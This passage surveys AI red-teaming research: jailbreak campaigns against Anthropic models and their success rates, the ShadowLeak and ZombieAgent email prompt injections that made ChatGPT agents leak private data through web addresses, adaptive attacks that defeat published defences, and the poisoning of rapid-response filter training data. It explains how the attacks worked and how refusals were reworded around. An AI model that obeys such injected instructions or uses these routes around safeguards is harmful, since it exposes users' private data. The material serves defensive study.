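Mitra compared the Gemma generations by running a new search on each one. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did much the same with three of Anthropic's closed models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco found that Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to break and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest, much as Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2. About two thirds of the extra jailbreaks on Fable 5.1 came from an attack that makes a single attempt at persuasion.

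### How the attacks differ

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from privacy to child safety, and attacked the models with four methods. Other researchers had published all four in 2023 and 2024, so the study shows how new models handle old methods, mostly in new wording. An open Qwen model with its refusals removed did the rewording.

The methods differ in how much they learn from the target. The simplest, h4rm3l, applies a fixed transformation to the request, such as encoding the text, splitting it up or wrapping it in a role-play template. It was built to chain transformations, but Franco applied six of them one at a time.

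In PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), the attacking model rewords the request using ordinary persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. The reworded request for the forged doctor's note might include a claim that a school needs a sample to train its staff. PAP is a static attack, but each request gets its own wording.

The other two methods are adaptive. In PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement), the attacking model reads the target's latest refusal and rewrites the prompt to get past it, for up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams. At each of up to three steps, TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) tries several versions of a prompt, scores the answers, drops the weakest versions and writes new variants of the rest.

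During each campaign, a scoring model flagged likely successes. Five judge models from five companies then checked every flagged answer, and Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. The judges differed a lot in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so for more than half of the confirmed jailbreaks, the other four judges all rated the answer harmful and Gemini did not. The panel could remove false successes but could not add harmful answers that the scoring model had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

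Franco also read a random sample of Fable 5.1's answers to PAP that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with something like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A tester who read only the first lines would have counted these answers as safe.

### Results

The table gives the ASR for each method. For PAIR and TAP, one attempt is a whole search on one request, however many prompts the search uses.

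| Attack | Reacts to answers? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| PAP | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (partial) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| TAP | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The last row is the fairest overall comparison, because all three models faced PAP and TAP on every request. PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, and Franco abandoned it on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

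h4rm3l's fixed transformations rarely succeeded. Its rates count each transformation separately, which makes them look lower next to TAP's, but even if each of the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the attacks would have succeeded on only 1% of requests. The study did not include a h4rm3l campaign on Fable 5.1, so its results don't show whether the latest release is still protected against these attacks.

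TAP did much better than h4rm3l. Much of its advantage may come from fresh wording and several tries rather than from adapting to the target's answers, since about half of its successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, presumably before it had any answers to use.

### Where Fable 5.1 lost ground

PAP, which sends a single persuasive message, succeeded on 33 requests against Fable 5 and 597 against Fable 5.1, a far larger increase than chance could produce. TAP, which runs a full search, went from 393 successes to 685, which is about as many as it had against Opus 4.8 and only somewhat more than PAP had against Fable 5.1.

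The losses were largest where a professional excuse sounds plausible, such as claiming that a compliance team wants to model a fraud. In the criminal and economic category, PAP's success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. The pattern was different in cybersecurity, where PAP and TAP together succeeded on 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1.

In child safety, TAP succeeded on 76 requests against Fable 5 and 41 against Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repair works. But PAP's successes rose from 1 to 34. The combined total therefore fell only from 77 to 75, although a developer that tested only with TAP would have reported a large improvement.

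Fable 5 did best regardless of how many judges had to agree, but the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on that number. Opus 4.8 is slightly worse if two votes are enough, at 9.91% against 9.75% for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 is three times as bad if all five judges must agree, at 4.11% against 1.37% for Opus 4.8.

### Prompts that drew no answer

Fable 5 often returned blank responses. Opus 4.8 produced some text in 91.0% of the PAP and TAP attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. A blank response can't be harmful, so a model that returns many blanks gets a lower ASR even if its answers are no safer.

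Suppose two models each face 100 attacks. One replies to all of them and gives 10 harmful answers, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. The other returns 50 blanks and 50 replies, 5 of them harmful, so its ASR is 5%. In both cases, 10% of the replies are harmful.

Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that returned text. Under TAP, the three models had similar rates, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Under PAP, their rates still differed widely, at 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%.

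The published rates imply that Fable 5 returned text in about half of the TAP attempts and three fifths of the PAP attempts. Excluding the blank responses nearly doubles its TAP rate and raises its PAP rate by about two thirds. Fable 5.1's published TAP rate was less than twice Fable 5's, so the adjustment removes most of that gap. Its PAP rate was 18 times as high as Fable 5's and is still 14 times as high after the adjustment.

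The adjustment is imperfect because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 returned blanks for the most dangerous requests, its remaining prompts were easier to handle safely. The adjustment also counts any text as a reply, including a written refusal.

Franco treats the blanks as the models declining to engage, but many may come from filters outside the models. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says both Fable models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, in which case the developer's program receives a normal response with no content. Opus 4.8 is not on the page's list of models with these classifiers. Anthropic also says it deliberately made Fable 5's filters block many more harmless requests than those at any earlier launch, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5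 had at launch, which fits the drop in blanks.

If so, much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from filters added around the model. The same filters target cybersecurity, which may explain why both Fable models did so well there. Blocking a request protects people as well as a refusal does, so the unadjusted ASR is still the better measure of the system as Franco tested it. But a developer that reuses that score for its next model needs to know whether the filters will stay the same.

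### What else changed between the two rounds

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, to write the attacks. A more persuasive attacker would succeed more often even against an unchanged target. Panfilov and colleagues found that the attacker's ability relative to the target's matters a great deal, so the change of attacker is a serious confound.

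Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains all the changes in the results. A better attacker should have raised the rates for PAP and TAP about equally, but the rise was much larger for PAP. It also shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety under TAP. The two Qwen models are also similar in size and origin.

The first reason is weak. PAP gets only one attempt, so the quality of the writing may matter more than in a search that can retry. The child-safety result could reflect a real repair in that category combined with a stronger attacker in the others. Attackers of similar size can also differ in ability, and Franco replaced the old one because better ones had become available.

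Replaying the same prompts on both models could settle much of this. PAP doesn't react to its target, so a tester could send the prompts written for Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 unchanged, and vice versa. The study's software logs every attempt. Franco suggests rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker but hasn't done it. Even that comparison would now be imperfect, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

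For TAP, the scoring model changed as well. In the first round, the judges confirmed only 54% to 60% of the successes that the scoring model flagged. In the Fable 5.1 round, where the attacking model did its own scoring, they confirmed 94%. If searches ended at the first flagged success, many in the first round stopped at an answer the judges later rejected, even though another step might have worked. This would make Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look safer under TAP than they were. But a stricter scoring model can also miss real successes, so the net effect is unclear. This problem doesn't affect the PAP results.

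All the requests went through a hosted gateway instead of directly to Anthropic, so it's uncertain which model answered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other testers of Fable 5 found Opus 4.8 had taken over in the middle of some tasks. That probably didn't happen often in this study, because Opus 4.8 was fairly easy to break on cybersecurity, and Fable 5 would have scored worse in that category if Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked requests.

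Anthropic's own tests give some support for the direction of the change. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. PAP sends single messages and can use this kind of claim. These results don't depend on Franco's attacking model, but "somewhat more often" describes a much smaller change than an 18-fold increase. The card came out on 1 September 2026, before the study included Fable 5.1, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study publicly.

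### Relying on the previous version's assessment

Franco concludes that it isn't safe to apply one version's assessment to the next, even for a point release. The evidence covers only one such upgrade, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Opus 4.8 belongs to a different line of models. The size of the increase under PAP is also very uncertain.

The advice is better supported than the figure, though, because the developer would need a new test whatever caused the increase. If Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade, Fable 5's 0.42% is a poor guide to it. If the newer attacker caused the increase, 0.42% had become too low even for Fable 5, because real attackers can use newer models too.

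### Defences that pass fixed attacks

Franco used general methods that weren't designed around Anthropic's safeguards. An attacker who studies a particular defence can do much better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

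The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of adaptive attack. One uses the target's internal parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt should help. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third keeps the best prompts from each round and has a language model mutate them, rather like Mitra's search. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to beat it, and they put no tight limit on computing power.

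The clearest results come from running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against models that use tools. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that add prompt text to keep the model on the user's task. The adaptive mutation search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the mutation search 96%.

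Filters held up little better. The search beat three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker might not have.

Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from instructions hidden in the material it read. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

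These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks and under different conditions. They also don't show how expensive a successful attack would be for a criminal, or that Anthropic's models would fail 90% of the time. But Nasr and colleagues consider general methods such as TAP, run on a small budget, too weak to establish robustness. By that standard, TAP's 5% to 9% success rate on the three Claude models is a minimum.

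Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Kramár and colleagues say the probes they built for Gemini do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because it pits many people's combined efforts against a single program. Still, a developer whose new model withstands an automated search can't assume it will withstand human attackers.

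## A patched data leak in ChatGPT that returned in another form

In August 2025, OpenAI patched a data leak in ChatGPT, and by December it had to patch a second leak of the same kind. Both attacks began with a prompt injection in an email and ended with private data on an attacker's server. The first patch added a rule about how ChatGPT could use web addresses. Nothing suggests that the rule had lapsed by the time of the second attack, which got the data out without breaking it.

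### The first leak

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour searching for material and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it also draws on their own messages. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, showed how an attacker could exploit this by emailing the user hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on his inbox, Deep Research read the attacker's email along with the others. It then took personal details from another message, added them to a web address belonging to the attacker, and opened it. This delivered the details to the attacker, because websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

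The user didn't have to click on anything and saw no sign of the leak. His employer's security software couldn't detect it either, because the request came from OpenAI's servers, not from his computer. ChatGPT already restricted the addresses from which it would load images into a chat, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

The agent at first refused blunt instructions to send personal data to an outside address. The researchers reworded and disguised the instructions over several rounds before the attack worked reliably. They report a final success rate of 100% but do not give the number of attempts.

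| | First leak (ShadowLeak) | Second leak (ZombieAgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Radware reported it to OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| OpenAI fixed it | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Radware published it | 18 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |

OpenAI made the first fix without telling Radware at the time, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, the company said it welcomes adversarial tests by researchers because they help it improve.

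### The rule and the way round it

The first attack depended on the agent adding private data to a URL. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it received them, even when explicitly instructed to add something. It isn't clear whether OpenAI enforced this in code or through the model's training and instructions.

In the second attack, the attacker's email contained a set of addresses. The agent didn't change the addresses, but the private data determined which ones it opened. The attacker could then work out the data from the server's log.

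The patch blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent could still send it out another way. The new version of the attack worked whenever a user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail. Radware says files that a user shares with ChatGPT could contain the same kind of instructions.

Radware found a similar gap in a rule about ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes about a user between conversations. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after it had used a connected service, such as Gmail, in the same chat. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards. An attacker who got instructions into the memory through a shared file could therefore make the leak recur in later chats.

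### The second rule

Tom's Hardware Italia reported that after the December fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, published on 28 January 2026, explains the reasoning behind this kind of safeguard but does not mention Radware or the two attacks.

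OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' accounts or conversations. If the crawler had already recorded an address before the agent tried to open it, the address probably doesn't contain the user's private data, so the agent can open it automatically. For any other address, the system either has the agent try a different website or shows the user a warning and lets them decide whether to open it.

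OpenAI decided that a list of trusted websites wouldn't be enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so attackers can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to their own site. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without thinking.

The timing of this safeguard is uncertain. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported leaks of this kind to OpenAI since 2023, dates the new address checks to around August 2025 in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. If he is right, OpenAI may already have been using the better check in one part of ChatGPT when Radware found the second leak in another. He warns that a safeguard doesn't protect features whose developers haven't adopted it. For example, an earlier address check was missing from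 ChatGPT's apps for iPhones and Macs.

### The property a test should have checked

OpenAI says the safeguard is meant to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same mechanism more broadly, as a way to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. This is close to what users want, which is that no private data reaches an outside party without their consent.

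The first patch checked only whether the agent had altered an address, which was how the first leak happened but not the harm itself.

| Attack after the first patch | Did the agent alter an address? | Did private data reach an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, replayed | No | No |
| Second attack | No | Yes |

Nobody seems to have published a replay of the first attack against the patched system, so the first row is inferred from the rule. If the rule held, the agent would have refused to add the data, and a tester would have correctly recorded a pass because that attack no longer leaked anything.

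So checking for the right property would not have been enough without a new attack. Stating the property is useful mainly because it guides the search for one. A tester who wants to know whether private data can still get out will look for other ways to leak it, not just new ways to talk the agent into altering an address.

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a check on the addresses from which ChatGPT loaded images. Rehberger tested it the same day and described the result in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He found that small pieces of data could still get out through separate requests, and that the check let through 9 of the 36 addresses he would have needed to send any letter or digit. The leak was slow and limited, and it involved images in a chat rather than an agent opening links. But the principle behind the second attack had been public for 21 months when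 Radware reported that attack. A replay test built only from the ShadowLeak report would have left out that principle.

To check for a leak, a tester can put an invented secret in a test mailbox, run an attack, and look at what arrives at an outside server. Searching each request for the secret would have caught neither of Radware's attacks, because the first disguised the data and the second spread it over many requests. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Egress* that splitting data over several requests lowered a single-request measure of leakage by 73%. They argue that developers should treat outgoing data as a security outcome in its own right. The tester therefore has to work out what an outsider could reconstruct from everything the agent sent during the session.

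The search also has to cover routes that don't involve web addresses opened by the browser. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a leak through the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A perfect rule for links would not have stopped it, but a test for data leaving the system by any route might have detected it. An automated attacker like the one OpenAI trained against Atlas could do some of this searching if it were rewarded for getting private data out, not just for breaking a particular rule.

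### Do such rules help?

Pascal Geenens, who heads threat intelligence at Radware, told Tom's Hardware Italia that guardrails are a quick way to stop a specific attack but not a fundamental solution. He thinks prompt injection will remain a real risk to organisations that use AI agents until someone finds such a solution. What happened after OpenAI introduced the first rule supports his view. Less than two months after OpenAI fixed the first leak, Radware had a second that complied with the new rule, and Radware says it worked every time.

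Radware sells security products, and both of its reports invite readers to join the trial of a product for protecting AI agents. The first recommends continuously monitoring an agent's behaviour as a more robust defence. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present OpenAI's safeguards as inadequate. That is a good reason to be cautious about its advice and the success rates it reports, but less reason to doubt that the leaks were real. According to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd, the outside platform that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the second attack before OpenAI fixed it.

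The case for the rules is that each one narrows the attacker's channel. At first he could receive a person's details in a single request to any address he chose. After the first rule he had to piece them together from many requests, which is slower and easier for a monitoring system to notice. The second rule also removed most of his control over the addresses. Rehberger, who doesn't work for either company, calls it a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but he says the problem isn't solved because an agent can still reveal a little through which already public addresses it opens. He says OpenAI's technical paper on the safeguard makes the same point. He suggests that stopping the agent from opening the same address repeatedly would reduce the leak further.

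OpenAI calls the safeguard one layer among several and says that it doesn't make a web page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different causes. Geenens is referring to the model following instructions it finds in an email, which neither rule changes. But a leak also depends on data being able to leave the system. If OpenAI could reliably control that, an injected instruction to send out private data would fail even if the model obeyed it. David C recommends this kind of fixed limit on a system's actions. The first rule was a poor example because it described only one form of the leak. The second is better because it is based on a reason why an address is unlikely to contain private data, whatever form the attack takes.

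None of these sources measures how much the extra effort deters attackers. The first rule can't have added much work for a skilled researcher. The second may have added more, but evidence that it held would have to come from people who tried to break it. Other developers are going through the same sequence. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described a comparable hole that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's rules for fetching web pages. Anthropic closed it by narrowing which links Claude may follow.

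### Variants of patched flaws in ordinary software

Makers of ordinary software have the same problem with narrow patches. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Maddie Stone (2022), a member of the team, counted 18 zero-days disclosed between January and 15 June 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of previously patched flaws. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021.

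Stone uses "variant" to mean a flaw closely related to an earlier one. In some cases the maker had blocked the reported attack's route without fixing the underlying fault, so attackers reached it by another route. One iPhone patch checked that a size was below a maximum, but not that it was above a minimum. In other cases a later change to the software had undone the patch.

The share for the whole year was slightly lower, at 17 of 41, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reported a share of 6 of 24 for 2020. Google cautions that the rise may partly reflect better detection of variants. The figures also don't show how often patches fail, because they cover only flaws that attackers exploited and leave out patches that held.

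A replay test would have caught some of these failures. Apple fixed a flaw in Safari in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022, as Stone recounts in a separate post. In 2019, a Microsoft patch for Internet Explorer failed to stop even the original attack. But according to Google's list for 2022, only two of the 17 variants involved a patch that a later change had undone. For most of the others, a tester would probably have needed to look for new ways to trigger the same flaw.

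Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning nobody can still exploit the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every variant. It recommends finding the flaw's root cause, looking for the same fault elsewhere, and checking the patch against the root cause rather than the reported attack. OpenAI's first rule would have failed that check because the agent's ability to send data out caused the leak, and the rule covered only one way of sending it.

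The standard is harder to meet for a language model. OpenAI can correct the code that decides which addresses an agent may open, but the model that reads the email has no faulty line of code to correct.

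## Training a defence on variants of a known attack

OpenAI's first rule against data leaks covered only the kind of leak that Radware had reported. A developer that wants a broader patch can have a language model write hundreds of variants of a reported attack, then train the defence on them all. In published tests, this works very well against attacks that closely resemble the original. It is less clear how well it works against other attacks, and attackers can also target the step that generates the variants.

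### Blocking a class of attacks after one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release. It proposed that developers instead watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), whose lead researcher lists an affiliation with Anthropic, reports that the company has since used this method in production. OpenAI repeats a similar process to harden Atlas.

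In the invented case of the forged doctor's note, the developer's monitoring finds a conversation in which the stage-prop request worked. The developer gives that request to a second model, which summarises the strategy and uses it to write a request for something else, such as a forged school certificate. After about 1,000 repetitions, the developer has a collection of requests that share a strategy but differ in wording and in what they ask for. The developer then trains a filter to distinguish these requests from harmless ones. The filter checks requests before they reach the main model, which stays unchanged.

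To test the method, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published strategies: PAIR, which Franco also used; ReNeLLM, which places the request inside a writing or coding task; Skeleton Key, in which the attacker asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing; many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance; Crescendo, which escalates over several messages; and Cipher, which encodes the request. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that they kept out of the filter's training data. The Cipher variant used a different code. The Crescendo variant disguised each message with a simple encoding, so it combined gradual escalation with something close to Cipher.

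The researchers protected GPT-4o and two small open models with Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta. After training on variants of a single example per strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. These reductions are relative to the starting rate, so an attack that had worked half the time would still work on 0.2% of attempts if it used one of the same strategies, and on 3.2%, or 16 times as often, if it was an unseen variant.

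Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants, including training a filter. Another was to have a model write text patterns that block any request containing matching text. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the attack success rate on familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants than the trained filter did, as one would expect from David C's objection to filters that block known phrases.

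Much of the trained filter's strength came from the number of variants. Its average ASR across familiar and unseen attacks was 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with the maximum number. When the researchers had fewer variants, they repeated them until the training set reached its usual size. The improvement therefore came from more distinct examples rather than more training text. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the ASR by about 40%, and the trend was uneven.

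Peng and colleagues found that all five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They consider the increases acceptable, and the trained filter's increase was minimal. The test probably understates the problem, though. The filter had trained on harmless requests from the same collection, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly have learned what WildChat requests look like. The requests had also passed two screens for inappropriate content, so few can have been borderline, the kind that Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense patch made the model refuse more often.

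A developer can only start using the method after noticing that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues think it suits defending against misuse that takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to step in. They say rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Why an attacker's own variants are harder to stop

The 93.6% figure is for variants that the researchers chose themselves. They seem to have generated the test attacks before updating the filter, so even PAIR and Crescendo, which are normally adaptive, were static in this test.

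An attacker whose request is blocked can change it and try again, and he needs only one version that works. The average over a few preset variants is a poor guide to how well the best variant he could find would work. Some of the preset variants were also fairly close to the training data. The Crescendo variant, for example, combined gradual escalation with encoded text, and the filter had already been trained on each separately, although with other codes.

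*Learning to Inject* (2026) suggests how large the difference can be for prompt injection. It describes an attack model that learned by trial and error to write injections against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Nasr and colleagues also attacked. Attacks from fixed templates never succeeded, while the trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time.

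Peng and colleagues also suggest that attackers who know about rapid response could design attacks around it. Huang and colleagues did this by targeting the training data instead of the finished filter.

### Corrupting the training data

The model that writes the variants has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can hide a prompt injection in it. Huang and colleagues wrote jailbreaks that carried such an injection. These texts still work as jailbreaks, so a developer who checks them accepts them as genuine examples. The variant-writing model then follows the hidden instruction and produces examples of the attacker's choosing. The developer trains the filter on those examples, all labelled as attacks.

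The attacker in this study could not change the harmless examples or any labels. In their main tests, Huang and colleagues corrupted at most 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. This took only 18 poisoned jailbreaks, each of which produced about three training examples. In the main experiment by Peng and colleagues, a single observed jailbreak produced about 1,000, so one poisoned text could presumably do more damage there.

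One of the attacks' two aims was to make the filter block harmless requests of a particular kind, such as those in a certain format, on a certain subject or about a certain company. In one test, a poisoned filter blocked every multiple-choice question. In another, it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. The average block rate was 77.8% across five targeted subjects and 4.7% for other subjects. Without the poisoning, the filter blocked almost none of these questions.

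The other aim was to make the filter miss harmful requests. The filter learned from the corrupted examples to treat an unrelated topic as a sign that a request was harmless, so an attacker could get past it by mentioning that topic. The filter missed 96% of plainly harmful requests with one such topic and 87% with references to Harry Potter, compared with 6% for a filter trained on clean data. The attack was less reliable when the request was itself a jailbreak, and the filter missed 55% of PAIR prompts rewritten to include Harry Potter. But the attack worked even with strategies that the filter had just learned to block.

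Both kinds of damage are regressions caused by the patch itself, and ordinary tests might not reveal them. Huang and colleagues trained each filter until it classified at least 90% of a held-out set correctly for every jailbreak strategy, so a filter could pass a replay of known attacks and still have the hidden weakness. A developer that tracked only the average refusal rate could also fail to notice that a filter blocked nearly all legal questions, because they make up a small part of ordinary traffic.

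Huang and colleagues tried detecting poisoned texts, by having another model inspect each collected jailbreak before the variant-writing step, and then cleaning the texts it flagged. The model missed 10.3% of the poisoned texts overall and 24.1% of the hardest to detect, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Cleaning worked badly. It removed everything in 35% of the correctly flagged cases and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding flagged texts would be safer, although an attacker could send more poisoned texts to make up for the losses.

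Having MetaSecAlign write the variants worked better. MetaSecAlign ignored the injections, and the share of harmless legal questions that the filter blocked fell from 98% to zero. The researchers tested this remedy only against the attack on legal questions, using fixed templates as injections. Nasr and colleagues had bypassed MetaSecAlign with an adaptive search, so Huang and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could do the same here.

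The experiments used Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models to write the variants. The results show a weakness in the pipeline's design, not that anyone has corrupted Anthropic's filters. Before publishing the attack, the researchers notified the developers whose systems they thought it might affect.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

Even a clean set of variants can be less useful than its size suggests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated tools that find prompt injections against agents. Both train an attack model by rewarding it whenever an injection works. The researchers then retrained the target agent on the successful injections, so the patch in this study changes the model instead of adding a filter.

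In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attack tool that succeeded more often produced less effective training data for a defence. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had been trained on: a fixed one and two adaptive searches, TAP and a mutation search from Nasr and colleagues. At its weakest, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks fell for the injection in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

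The researchers repeated the comparison with a small Llama model and with a second way of retraining. In reward training, the agent attempts tasks and earns a reward if it completes the user's request without obeying the injection. In imitation training, it copies the steps it took when there was no injection. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

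| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks, and the fourth comparison went the other way by one task. Even the largest gap, 19 against 11, is not conclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if the two results were independent. It is safer to conclude that the larger collection gave no visible advantage, even though on Qwen3-4B it had two thirds more attacks.

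He and colleagues think the reason is that many of the attacks were rewordings of each other. Quality-diversity search, the method Mitra used, is meant to prevent this. PISmith and RL-Hammer do encourage some variety. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) pushes for more varied wording while few attacks succeed and eases off as the success rate rises. This makes sense for a tool built to show that a defence can fail, because one effective method of attack is enough to show it. RL-Hammer can reward attacks whose wording differs from earlier ones, but according to He and colleagues, its developers found that the attack model could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

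This is compatible with the rapid-response results, in which more variants helped a great deal. Peng and colleagues gave their filter at least one example of every strategy in the test, so it could learn from the extra variants to recognise each strategy in new wording. The agent trained on PISmith's thousands of attacks may instead have learned a few tricks very thoroughly and been left unprepared for others.

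### Grouping attacks by technique

PIPETTE tries to measure the variety of attack techniques directly. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces thousands of these descriptions to 32 recurring techniques and treats each attack as a mixture of a few of them.

Suppose an attacker wants the model that scores CVs to approve his candidate. He might write in the CV that the assessment is finished and a new task follows, or present his instruction as an item on the recruiter's checklist. A hundred CVs that announce a finished assessment in different words would count as one technique, and disguising the instruction as a checklist item would count as another.

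When a new attack arrives, a second model grades how well the known techniques explain it, on a scale that the researchers convert to a score E between 0 and 1. A mere rewording should score close to 1 and a new technique close to 0. In addition to the usual reward for success, the attack model earns

extra reward = S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack with a score of 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing extra however original it is, which stops the attack model from producing strange but useless text. PIPETTE updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attack model can't earn the extra reward by returning to an old trick.

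The researchers used the same score to check whether the older tools had stopped finding new techniques. At nine points during each tool's run, they listed the techniques in its successful attacks and measured how well the list explained a separate set of published attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of these points, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This is consistent with the older tools repeating the same techniques, although nobody has checked the grading model's scores against human judgements.

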